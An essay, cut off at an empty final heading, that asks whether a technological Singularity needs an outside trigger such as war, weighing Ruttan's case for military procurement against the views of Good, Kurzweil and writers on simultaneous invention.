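# Does a technological Singularity need a trigger such as war?

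## What the question asks

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that the earlier pace no longer predicts what follows. Most writers who expect one think it will come through machines that improve machines. Some people think it would also need a trigger, an event outside the research process, such as a major war, that starts or speeds up a technical change. Their main evidence is the mid-twentieth century, when nuclear power, computers and much else grew out of military work.

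The atomic bomb is the most striking case. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found what looked like barium, which they could not explain. Over the Christmas holiday the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, according to the American Physical Society's short history *December 1938*. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place on 16 July 1945, according to the chronology in the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb*. Getting from an unexplained chemical result to a working weapon took six years and seven months, and the Second World War was under way for all but roughly the first nine months.

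The dates alone cannot show whether the war produced the bomb, partly because they depend on where we start counting. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had already bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, but as Segrè (1989) pointed out in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, almost five years passed before anyone realised what the neutrons were doing. One chemist, Ida Noddack, suggested that the nucleus might have broken up, but nobody pursued the idea. If we count from 1934, it took eleven years to reach the Trinity test, almost half of them in peacetime, while physicists were misreading their own results.

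### Three meanings of the word

At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "singularity" and found three main groups among them: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a limit to prediction. (One of the nine, progress that becomes infinite within a finite time, has few if any defenders.)

The oldest sense of "Singularity" is accelerating change, in which each technology helps to make the next, so progress speeds up. Writers usually trace the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled him once talking about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a "law of accelerating returns", in which the rate of exponential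 growth itself grows exponentially, and he dates the Singularity to 2045, according to the wiki of the forum LessWrong.

An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, the feedback process in which machines that can design better machines produce ever more capable successors. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that machines far better than any human at intellectual work would design all later machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each cycle only requires training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories.

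The idea that the Singularity limits prediction comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as the point where "our old models must be discarded". He expected it to follow from superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had meant only normal progress by the term.

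In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these senses support each other, but the strong versions contradict each other. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 cannot also hold that the world after smarter-than-human machines is unpredictable, or that progress will outpace the trend once machines do the research.

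In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), von Neumann argued that faster technology had enlarged the area an operation affected much more than it had shortened the time the operation took, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. An intelligence explosion would remove that limit. In Yudkowsky's version for MIRI, progress moves from the time scale of neurons to that of transistors.

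Whether a war could be necessary depends on which sense of "Singularity" is meant. If technology follows a smooth exponential through war and peace alike, no particular war can be essential to it. An intelligence explosion, however, has a threshold, and research could conceivably stall below it without an outside push. Vinge wrote of a "precipitating event", but he pictured researchers who were only adjusting some parameters and were surprised by the result. Such an event is part of the research process, so it is not an outside trigger like a war.

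### Four claims about war

Von Neumann and Good both worked on wartime technical projects. Von Neumann wrote reports on shock waves, including one in 1943 for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most US wartime research contracts. McClenahan, in *Manhatten Project Unsung Hero*, credits him and Ulam, among others, with the calculations for the "Fat Man" implosion bomb. Good joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in May 1941. According to MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, he helped specify the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, while there, and talked with Alan Turing about whether machines could be intelligent.

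By Ulam's account, von Neumann was already fascinated by turbulence in the mid-1930s, before the war, and for several years he had felt that such problems needed heavy numerical work. That need became urgent at Los Alamos, where calculation by hand would have taken prohibitively long, and Ulam calls this "the final spur". How many years later would von Neumann have taken up such work without the war?

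Counterfactual delay is how many years later a technology would have arrived without the event that gets the credit for it. Suppose a country goes to war in 1940, and in 1942 a firm there starts selling a light rechargeable battery, mostly to the army. The battery would appear in a list of wartime inventions, but we can't tell from the date alone whether the war made it arrive sooner. If the firm had been working on it since 1930 and would have finished in 1944 without army orders, the delay is two years. If nobody had thought of such a battery until the army set up a laboratory, and peacetime demand would not have produced one until 1965, the delay is twenty-three years. If the firm was on course to finish in 1941 but lost half its chemists to an explosives plant, the war held the battery back by a year, and the delay is minus one.

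People who connect war with the Singularity often run together four claims, and each one says something different about the delay:

- War is necessary. Without a great war the Singularity never comes, so the delay is infinite.
- War is sufficient. A big enough war brings a Singularity about, and would do so even where none was otherwise on the way.
- War brings the Singularity forward. It would come anyway, some finite number of years later.
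- War changes which technologies come first. The delay is longer for some technologies than for others, so the order of arrival changes.

An argument can shift from "never" to "later" within a single sentence. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an article on the origins of the bomb, raises the argument that without Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, nuclear weapons would not have existed, or at least not so early. Those claims are very different, since "not so early" might mean a delay of eighteen months. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, considers the letter less central to the project's success than people think, which would suggest a shorter delay.

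Sufficiency is the easiest of the four to challenge, because one good counterexample is enough. Germany was at war from 1939, and Hahn and Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin. Yet Restricted Data describes the German bomb project as stillborn, with modest work on reactors and no great rush for a weapon. Ord (2022), a report on the bomb's development, sets out the scientific, engineering and political prerequisites for making one, with many examples of nations that failed to meet them. Two world wars have also passed without a Singularity. A defender can narrow the claim and say that war is sufficient once the research is ready. But research that advanced might produce the result in the same year without a war, in which case the war would not have sped it up.

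The nuclear case suggests that war can change the order in which technologies arrive. Von Neumann remarked in 1955 that reactor technology was only a decade and a half old, and that for most of that time the effort had gone mainly into making plutonium for bombs rather than power. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* suggests that without the Second World War, commercial reactors would have come later but developed more sustainably and spread more widely. The article admits that this is speculation. If this is right, the war sped up the first reactors but delayed widespread nuclear electricity, and a single figure for its effect on nuclear technology would hide both effects.

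All such figures are judgements. Writing about a world without Einstein, Wellerstein warns that history is a chaotic system and that nobody can change one variable and know what would follow. That is fair, but some guesses are better supported than others. Without the war, the delay would probably have been short if several teams were already close to a result, and longer if the work needed money that only a frightened government would spend. Anyone who credits a war with an invention has already made such an estimate, usually without writing it down.

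### A higher level or a faster rate

Even if a war speeds up progress, it matters whether it raises productivity once or makes it grow faster from then on. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year. If a war raises it by 10% at once and growth then continues at 2%, the economy gains just under five years of ordinary progress, and fifty years later it is still 10% ahead of where it would have been. If the war instead raises the growth rate to 3%, the economy is 63% ahead after fifty years, and after a hundred it is more than two and a half times as productive as it would have been. A Singularity is a change in the growth rate, and a much larger one than this. A list of wartime inventions, however long, is evidence only of one-time gains until somebody shows that growth stayed faster.

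Can a jump in level turn into faster growth? It depends on how strongly knowledge feeds on itself. Sandberg discusses a simple model in which the stock of knowledge X grows according to

X′ = g·X^φ

where X′ is the amount of new knowledge per year, g is a constant, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, g·X^(φ−1). With φ equal to 1 the growth rate is constant. With φ below 1 it falls as knowledge accumulates. With φ above 1 it keeps rising, and X runs off to infinity at a finite date. (Sandberg does not take the infinity literally. Something outside the model would intervene first, though the model may still fit the years before.)

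Suppose that knowledge is growing by 2% a year when a war doubles it overnight. The figures are invented, and the arithmetic follows from the equation:

| φ | Growth rate before | Growth rate just after | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.4% | 41 |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 35 |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 25 |

In the bottom row the jump does lead to faster growth, and the date at which X becomes infinite moves from fifty years away to twenty-five. Without the war, the economy would still reach the same doubled level and the same 4% growth, twenty-five years later. In every row the war moves the economy along a path it was going to follow anyway. So within this model a one-time gain can bring a Singularity forward but can never be necessary for one. War could be necessary only if it permanently changed g or φ, or if it got research past a barrier that the equation leaves out and that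 peacetime research would never cross. The barrier is more plausible, and the most likely one is money, because a project could be too expensive and too uncertain for anyone to fund in peacetime.

Economists usually look for changes in the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's output grows by 3% in a year while its labour and capital together grow by 2%, its TFP has grown by about 1%. The measure is especially useful for studying wars, because a war can raise output a great deal without any technical progress by putting idle workers and factories to use.

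The inventions most likely to raise TFP growth for decades are general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the electronic computer, which both von Neumann and Good worked on during the war. These technologies raise productivity across many industries, which a bomb does not. One has to weigh such gains against crowding out, the loss of civilian research or investment when its people, money or materials go to the war, as happened on a small scale with the chemists in the explosives plant. Crowding out is easy to miss because there is no record of the inventions it prevented.

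The dispute has three main positions. The first is that a great war is needed, because only war or the fear of it gets governments to fund new general-purpose technologies on the necessary scale. The economist Vernon Ruttan raised roughly this worry. The second is that no war is needed, because technology accelerates by its own feedback and everyday rivalry supplies the motive. Vinge thought the competitive advantage of each advance in automation was so compelling that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. The third is that war is mostly a setback, because it destroys or diverts more research than it speeds up. Someone who holds the second or third position could still believe that the Second World War brought the atomic bomb forward by ten years.

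## The case that a major war is needed

The economist Vernon Ruttan came to this argument reluctantly. In an earlier book, he had concluded that government had helped to develop the technology of almost every industry in which the United States led the world. While preparing seminars in the winter of 2002–2003, he noticed how much of that help had come from the armed forces. Ruttan (2006) admits in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that the issue had been "sitting there in plain sight" and that he had been unable or unwilling to see it.

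The argument runs through the book and several shorter papers, and it has five steps:

1. Long-run growth comes from general-purpose technologies, and each of these eventually runs out of improvements, so growth needs new ones.
2. A new one takes decades of funding before it pays.
3. Private firms will not wait that long, because most of the gain goes to other people.
4. Governments will pay on that scale only under the threat of a major war.
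5. So without such a threat, new general-purpose technologies will come late or not at all.

For the fourth step, Ruttan asked whether anything other than a major war, or the threat of one, would get the US government to pay. He found little hope in the alternatives.

For the first step, he relies on other economists' estimates. In a lecture with the same title as the book, *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Ruttan credits electricity with close to half of US productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, and computers and related technology with about half since the early 1990s. But these technologies mature. Coal-fired generating units stopped getting bigger in about 1960, at around 1,000 megawatts, because boilers could not withstand higher temperatures and pressures. After that, electricity was no longer a leading source of growth.

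The second step relies on how long technologies took to develop. Ruttan lists seven, from interchangeable parts to satellites, that took roughly fifteen to thirty years to go from discovery or invention to a commercially viable product. In 1968 the economist Edwin Mansfield reviewed almost fifty technologies and found that nearly all had taken less than ten years. Ruttan's seven may have been slow because they were so general, but all seven also had military backing, so we can't tell from the list whether a general-purpose technology with civilian funding takes as long.

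A formal model by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg supports the third step. Ruttan (2008) discusses it in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*. Suppose a company could develop a new kind of chip for $1 billion, and the chip would be worth $5 billion to the makers of cars, telephones and medical scanners. If the company can collect only $800 million of that through its prices, it won't develop the chip, even though everyone together would be $4 billion better off. The users have a similar problem. A carmaker that finds a new use for the chip gives the chip company a reason to improve it, which helps the telephone makers, but they don't pay the carmaker. So everyone invests less than would be best for all of them, and innovation is "too little and too late".

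War plays no part in this model. A tax-funded civilian agency could fill the gap just as well, and Ruttan himself concludes that public investment is needed, whatever its source. War enters the argument only at the fourth step, which is a claim about politics.

Ruttan's main evidence for that claim is the atomic bomb. The project was expected to cost about $100 million in 1942, but had cost about $2 billion by the time of the Trinity test, or roughly $20 billion in 2000 dollars. Ruttan finds it hard to believe that the US political system would have supported anything like this without war or the threat of it. In *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, Ruttan (2005) says that only agriculture and health have won lasting public support for civilian programmes to develop commercial technology. He notes that a programme under a 1965 act, which paid universities to give technical help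 to small and medium-sized businesses, lost its funding because of the Vietnam War. That example partly weakens his case, because it shows war taking money away from civilian technology.

### What the military paid for

Ruttan's cases are mostly about procurement, the government's purchase of goods, here mainly weapons and equipment. He uses the word broadly to include research contracts, and he counts spending by the civilian space and atomic energy agencies as well as the armed forces.

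Buying things would matter so much, compared with funding research, because of learning by doing, the fall in unit cost that comes with accumulated production. Suppose a new device costs $100 when its maker has produced a thousand of them, and the cost falls by 20% every time total production doubles. Civilian customers will pay only $30. The cost doesn't reach $30 until the maker has produced about 42,000, so somebody has to buy tens of thousands of devices at prices that no civilian would pay. An army that wants a lighter radio or a more accurate missile may be happy to pay those prices until the cost has fallen enough for the civilian market to take over.

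A government can pay for the original idea, for its development into something that works, or for the first large batch of products. In Ruttan's cases the military rarely paid for all three:

| Technology | Source of the idea | Who paid for development | First large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable parts | French arms makers | US Army armories | US Army |
| Jet airliner | Engineers in Britain and Germany, at first with their own resources | Armed forces, and Boeing | US Air Force, for tankers |
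| Nuclear power | Chemists in Berlin | US Army, then the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission | US Navy, for submarines |
| Electronic computer | A professor at Iowa State | US Army, then all three services | Armed forces and weapons laboratories |
| Transistor | Bell Laboratories | Bell, and the US Army | Armed forces and space programme |
| Internet | RAND in California and a British civilian laboratory | The Pentagon's research agency | The agency's own research centres |

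(The book also covers the space industries, which grew out of the contest that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik.)

The armories are the oldest case. Congress authorised them in 1794, after private contractors had served the army badly, and the two main ones were at Springfield, Massachusetts, and Harpers Ferry, Virginia. Craftsmen had until then filed each gun's parts by hand to make them fit together. At Harpers Ferry the inventor John Hall built machines that made rifle parts so alike that any part would fit any rifle, and by 1834 a contractor in Connecticut was making parts that fitted Hall's rifles too. Up to half of Hall's workmen were developing machinery, which made the rifles slightly more expensive than Springfield's guns, and the army's head of ordnance repeatedly had to defend the cost. A private gunmaker would have struggled to find such a patient customer. Former armory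 workers later took the methods into sewing machine manufacture, and the methods eventually reached Henry Ford's car factories. But most of Hall's work took place in the long peace after the War of 1812, so although it is good evidence for the value of military money, it is weak evidence that a major war is needed.

Boeing is a clearer case of a military order solving a commercial problem. In the late 1940s its engineers were considering a jet airliner, but the company doubted that initial sales would cover the development cost. It built a prototype that could become either an air force tanker or an airliner. Ruttan reports an estimated cost of about $16 million, much of which Boeing could charge to its existing air force contracts, so the company had to find only about $3 million itself. The air force then ordered the tanker, which settled the financing of the airliner, the Boeing 707. Boeing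 later lost a 1965 competition to build a large military transport and used the losing design as the starting point for its first wide-bodied airliner, the 747. The military competition prompted the early design work, but the first orders came from airlines, beginning with Pan American in 1966.

Ruttan makes his strongest claim about nuclear power, which he says "would not have been developed at all" without military money. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in 1957, using a design adapted from submarine reactors. It and its successors ran on enriched uranium, and Ruttan cites an estimate that until at least the mid-1970s commercial reactors would not have been economic without the enrichment plants built for weapons. He also quotes Chauncey Starr, an industry veteran, who thought that without the threat of war,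 fission would have remained mostly an academic subject, with a few small reactors making isotopes for medicine and industry.

One weakness in the enrichment argument is that a country could have had nuclear power without enrichment plants, since Canada chose reactors that run on natural uranium. Ruttan could reply that the Canadians were choosing among designs for a technology that the wartime bomb project had already shown to work. A bigger difficulty is that nuclear power, his best example of a technology that needed a war, was a disappointing general-purpose technology and his weakest example of one that produced growth. Its supporters expected electricity "too cheap to meter", but construction costs quadrupled in little more than a decade, and American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the time Ruttan was writing. He thinks a slower start might have left the industry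 in better shape.

Computers did produce growth, and the military's part in developing them is hard to dispute. John Atanasoff of Iowa State University conceived an electronic digital computer in 1937 and had a small prototype by 1940. But the US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose one, because it needed firing tables for its artillery. It did so against the advice of most American computing experts, and the final cost was around ten times the first estimate. The machine was ready only after the war had ended, and its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. Ruttan cites the economist Kenneth Flamm's list of nineteen early American computer projects that had government support up to 1955. The armed forces helped to pay for all of them, including UNIVAC, which the Census Bureau had ordered. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth step, since it suggests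 that even when a civilian agency wanted a computer, the military helped to fund it.

Private industry was in less of a hurry. In 1950 the president of IBM reportedly thought that one machine on display at its New York headquarters could solve all the important scientific problems that involved calculation. IBM changed its mind during the Korean War, when government agencies and defence companies signed letters of intent for a new computer. Many withdrew when they heard the rent would be $15,000 a month, but IBM built it anyway. The first one delivered outside the company went to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

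IBM's most valuable contract was for SAGE, an air force system for tracking enemy bombers with radar and directing fighters and missiles against them. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun as a navy-funded flight simulator. The navy was losing interest by 1950, and the air force took over most of the funding. SAGE's builders needed computers that could process radar signals as they arrived, exchange data over telephone lines, show results on screens and serve many operators at once. They also worked out how to mass-produce reliable magnetic memory. IBM built 54 computers for the system and put most of these advances into its first fully transistorised commercial machine.

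The internet began as ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started in the late 1960s. It used packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces and sends each by whatever route is free. Paul Baran had proposed this at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the air force. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, made a similar proposal in the mid-1960s, so the idea at least didn't depend on American military money. ARPA paid for the computers that routed the packets, the first of which was ready in 1969. It also supplied the users. Several university researchers resisted joining, but the agency could insist because their computer centres depended on its grants.

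After a successful public demonstration in 1972, ARPA looked for someone else to run the network but failed to interest the telephone company AT&T. The network didn't pass fully into private hands until the mid-1990s, so for more than twenty years a private owner could have had it and didn't want it, as the third step of Ruttan's argument would lead us to expect. It is less clear that the threat of war was the reason for the spending, since one of ARPA's motives was to save money on computers by letting its researchers share them.

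### The transistor

The transistor is the best test of the argument, because a private company had both the idea and a use for it. Bell Laboratories was the research arm of the American telephone system. In the late 1930s its director of research, Mervin Kelly, told the physicist William Shockley that he wanted electronic devices to replace the metal contacts in telephone exchanges. Vacuum tubes could do the job, but they were bulky, hot and unreliable. After the war Bell set up a group to look for something better, and in December 1947 two of Shockley's colleagues, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, produced the first working transistor.

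Bell's work on the transistor shows that private firms can be patient, since about a decade passed between Kelly's request and the invention, with a war in between. The transistor's later development supports Ruttan better. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor research and development. It also financed a large transistor factory for Western Electric, the telephone system's manufacturer, and subsidised factories for four other companies. The Corps's own laboratory found a way to replace the hand soldering of components. Military buyers usually insisted on a second supplier, so know-how spread between firms. According to Ruttan's lecture, defence and related buyers still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960. The lecture gives no source for that figure, so it needs some caution, but the early market was surely heavily military. The Minuteman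 II missile and the space programme then bought integrated circuits, which put many transistors on a single chip, before ordinary customers could afford them.

How much later would all this have come without the military? Ruttan tries to answer in an appendix, by writing a short history of computing in a world where the Second World War and the Cold War had no effect on commercial technology. The table compares some of his imagined dates with the real ones:

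| Event | Real date | Ruttan's date without the military | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electronic digital computer | 1940 | 1940 | 0 |
| First transistor | 1947 | 1947 | 0 |
| First commercial electronic computer | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | 1968 | 10 |
| Minicomputer with integrated circuits | 1965 | 1980 | 15 |
| Packet-routing computer | 1969 | 1992 | 23 |
| Internet browser | 1990 | 2002 | 12 |

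In Ruttan's imagined history, the two basic inventions keep their actual dates. Delays begin with turning them into products, and mostly grow longer as each product waits for the one before. Computers first have a measurable effect on productivity in 2010. In the real history, Ruttan sees them helping productivity growth to recover starting in the early 1990s, so doing without the military delays the effect by somewhat less than twenty years. Other historians of computing estimate a delay of a decade or more.

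Ruttan acknowledges that his dates for a world without military money are subjective, and some look too late. He puts the transistor's first commercial use in 1965, eighteen years after its invention, although Bell had wanted such a device for its own exchanges all along. Bell was losing money on hot, unreliable tubes and would probably have moved faster. But even if we accept every date, that world still gets chips, personal computers and an internet, ten or twenty years later than ours. This supports the claim that war speeds up technology but counts against the claim that war is necessary. Of all Ruttan's cases, only nuclear power supports the claim that war is necessary.

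### Objections

In 1913 the German economist Werner Sombart argued that war and preparation for war had created the institutions of capitalism. The historian John Nef objected in *War and Human Progress* (1950) that careful study does not support the apparent link between war and economic development. According to Ruttan, who had once agreed with him, Nef thought that war only seems to produce inventions because governments suddenly buy many things that draw on knowledge built up earlier, much of it in peacetime.

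Studies funded by the US government later disagreed on a similar question. In the 1960s, a Defense Department study called HINDSIGHT found that most of the research behind twenty major weapons systems had come from military needs. The National Science Foundation then commissioned two studies, which found that earlier science with no military purpose had mattered much more. Both findings could easily be correct, because HINDSIGHT looked back only twenty years and the other studies looked back a good deal further. For example, a history of the atomic bomb that went back only a few years would start with the US Army and miss the earlier work of two chemists in Berlin.

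Ruttan's cases fit Nef's account of where ideas come from quite well, but that account doesn't rebut the argument about procurement. Useful knowledge can sit in journals for years until somebody pays to turn it into a product, and Ruttan claims that for these technologies the military usually paid.

A more serious problem is how Ruttan chose his cases. He set out to show that military procurement had been a major source of technology, and he picked technologies for which it had been. To find out whether military money is necessary, one would have to list all the important general-purpose technologies and count how many had it. Ruttan himself supplies two large exceptions. Thomas Edison and other private businessmen developed electric power, which by Ruttan's figures contributed as much to American productivity as the computer did. Ruttan also expected biotechnology to be the most important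 source of new general-purpose technologies in the early twenty-first century, although private foundations, the civilian science and health agencies, and the national energy laboratories provided almost all of its funding for the first three decades.

The best reply is that neither exception shows what would happen to a technology like the computer. Edison could make a lot of progress with a workshop and a few investors, while a modern project may need billions before it sells anything. Biotechnology drew on the health budget, and voters will pay for health even when no one is threatening them. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the argument to technologies that are too expensive for investors and too remote from anything voters already care about.

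Ruttan also says little about military projects that never benefited the civilian economy, though one of his footnotes describes a related failure. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors spent heavily for more than a decade on a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used, and Congress ended the demonstration project in the 1980s. Estimating how often this kind of government spending produces a general-purpose technology requires counting such failures too.

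Ruttan studied mainly the United States, reasoning that it led in developing these technologies after 1945. But the country was also rich, with a huge domestic market, strong universities and large companies, and we can't separate the effect of military money from the effects of these advantages by studying one country. Other countries sometimes did as well with much less military money. By the early 1980s Japanese companies were making better and cheaper memory chips than the leading American companies, with a far smaller military market. But Japan was entering an industry whose early costs the Pentagon had already helped to cover, so its success doesn't show what would have happened if no country had had a military customer.

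The hardest objection to answer is that the money and people would have been put to other uses. Ruttan concedes that the military programmes were "inordinately expensive" and that in most cases nobody has worked out whether they were worth it. During the Cold War a series of critics argued that defence work slowed civilian industry by taking its scientists and engineers. Ruttan mentions these critics in his first chapter, but when he imagines the history of computing without military money, he puts nothing in its place. Without SAGE, some of the engineers who built it would have gone to IBM or Bell, and taxpayers would have had more money to spend on what those companies made.

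His history of aircraft gives a small example of the same loss. In the late 1930s Boeing introduced the first airliner with a pressurised cabin, but built only ten before military work pushed the plane out of production. During the war, according to Ruttan, the industry froze new designs and concentrated on mass-producing old ones.

Ruttan's dates are better treated as upper limits than as central estimates. If the SAGE engineers had been left to the market, only a few would have needed to work on the right projects to shorten his delays considerably, and nobody knows how many would have. A defender of Ruttan would say that the engineers would have worked on products that made money within a few years, because that is what private firms fund, and this may be true of most of them.

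### From growth to the Singularity

Ruttan feared that productivity growth in the United States would slow once the military stopped supplying new technologies. He did not write about a Singularity. Nobody seems to have argued in comparable detail that a Singularity would need a war, so that claim is best treated as an extension of his argument.

The extension also assumes that only a frightened government will pay to develop machines that can improve machines. Whether that is true depends on which of Ruttan's cases such machines resemble. A reactor is worth nothing to a power company until somebody has spent a fortune finding out how to build it, so without government money the work may stop for good. Each generation of computers, by contrast, was useful enough to sell, and the sales helped pay for the next. A war might therefore be necessary if machines that improve machines develop like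 reactors, because peacetime research could stall for lack of money. If they develop like computers, Ruttan's dates imply that a world without the military would still reach a Singularity, ten or twenty years later.

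## The case that growth needs no outside trigger

People who think the Singularity needs no trigger argue that each technology makes the next one easier to produce, so growth sustains itself. A war can change when the Singularity happens but isn't needed to start it. They would expect the outcome in Ruttan's imagined world without the military, where people still get chips and an internet, only later. Some people go further and think a big enough war is the most likely thing to stop a Singularity.

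### Good's feedback argument

Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Three years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had explained how he expected this to happen. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, we could then probably build one with a baby's, and for a small percentage more we could have a baby Newton. We would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

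Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, but thought this unlikely. His paper mentions war only as a possible result. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. He hoped, though, that an American and a Russian machine would connect to each other instead.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of runaway growth back to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into steps, which LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* reproduces. He argues that there will be AI before long, then AI that is better than us, then AI that is far better still. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step, meaning that nothing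 gets in the way. No step requires a war, though a war that wrecked the laboratories would be a defeater.

Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, tried in 1985 to estimate how quickly this feedback would work. In his model, which Sandberg reviews, the research community consists of a fixed number of humans plus the machines that a yearly budget can buy. A larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. In this model, cutting the budget a hundredfold delays infinite growth considerably but doesn't prevent it. With a budget of one unit a year, growth becomes infinite less than five years after machines reach roughly human ability. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one.

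The weakness in this case is that Solomonoff's projection starts only once machines reach human ability. Ruttan worried that nobody would pay in peacetime for the expensive work that comes before then. Good thought the whole project would be "cheap at the price", but he didn't say who would pay for the early stages, such as a machine with a lizard's intelligence.

### Kurzweil's chart

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, beginning with the kind of tabulating machine that the US Census used in 1890. On a logarithmic scale, where each gridline is ten times the one below, the points rise along a fairly smooth line that bends slightly upwards. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years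 between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of that line. Earlier computers used separate transistors, and before those, vacuum tubes and relays. Kurzweil thinks that whenever one method runs out of improvements, another takes over. He often points out that the trend continued through two world wars and the Great Depression.

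If wars had driven most of the growth in computing power, the chart would show long flat stretches in peacetime and big steps in the 1910s and 1940s. It has no such pattern, which is evidence against the idea that computing needed a war to advance at all. The chart is much weaker evidence about delays. With a doubling time of three years, a ten-year delay leaves about a tenth of the computing power. On a chart that covers more than a dozen powers of ten, that lowers a point by one gridline, and the points are already scattered, so Ruttan's nine-year delay to the first commercial computer would be hard to see.

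Kurzweil's line also reflects the influence of war. One of his machines is a British codebreaking device from the Second World War, and the armed forces helped to pay for most American computers of the early 1950s. Nobody knows what the line would look like without the wars. Kurzweil takes the faster doubling after 1950 as a sign that growth feeds on itself, but the Pentagon started buying computers in earnest at about the same time, so military demand may also explain it.

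The theory behind the chart also has a gap. Sandberg shows that if knowledge and technology drive each other, as Kurzweil assumes, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil gets faster growth by adding resources for computing that grow exponentially for reasons outside the model. Sandberg sees no reason why those resources wouldn't respond to the growth of knowledge, and if they did, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil doesn't accept that result because he considers infinite knowledge too unlikely. But as the model stands, the money for more computing has to come from outside it, and for a couple of decades it often came from an army or an air force.

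Kurzweil claims more broadly that major changes of every kind are coming faster, but the evidence for this is poor. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points from cosmic and human history and fitted them to an S-shaped curve, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such changes doubles every decade. Modis then criticized both Kurzweil's method and the assumption that the data were independent. I doubt that the data support either a coming slowdown or runaway growth if they fit both equally well.

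The economist Robin Hanson found that a few long periods of steady growth fit estimates of world output over two million years better than one continuous acceleration does. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, and each change of pace was quick by the standards of the previous period. On this account, something has to start each new period, and Hanson credits new technologies that changed the structure of the economy. Kurzweil's chart falls entirely inside the last period, so it provides little evidence about what would start another.

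### Simultaneous invention

If inventions arrive when their parts exist, we should often find several people making the same one independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention needed capable people and a stock of earlier inventions to combine. Nobody can build a steamboat without boats and steam engines, but once a society has both, somebody will probably combine them.

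The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that such multiple discoveries were the normal case, and that many discoveries look like the work of one person only because rivals gave up when they saw that somebody else had published first.

Two of Ruttan's technologies, packet switching and the jet engine, fit this pattern. Cases like these also give a rough estimate of how much later a technology would have arrived without its first inventor. If a rival was two years behind, the delay would have been about two years.

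But besides adding or removing an inventor, a war changes what everyone can afford to work on. We can't tell from Davies's proposal for packet switching, for example, who would have paid for ARPANET without the Pentagon. Two inventors may also be working on the same thing because both are responding to the same war, or the fear of it.

A list of successes also leaves out possible inventions that nobody made. Fission was nearly one of these, since physicists misread Fermi's results for almost five years. So the parts can be available for some time before anyone puts them together. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that ideas don't depend on a particular person or war, but it is weaker evidence about turning those ideas into products, the stage where most of Ruttan's delays begin.

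### War as an obstacle

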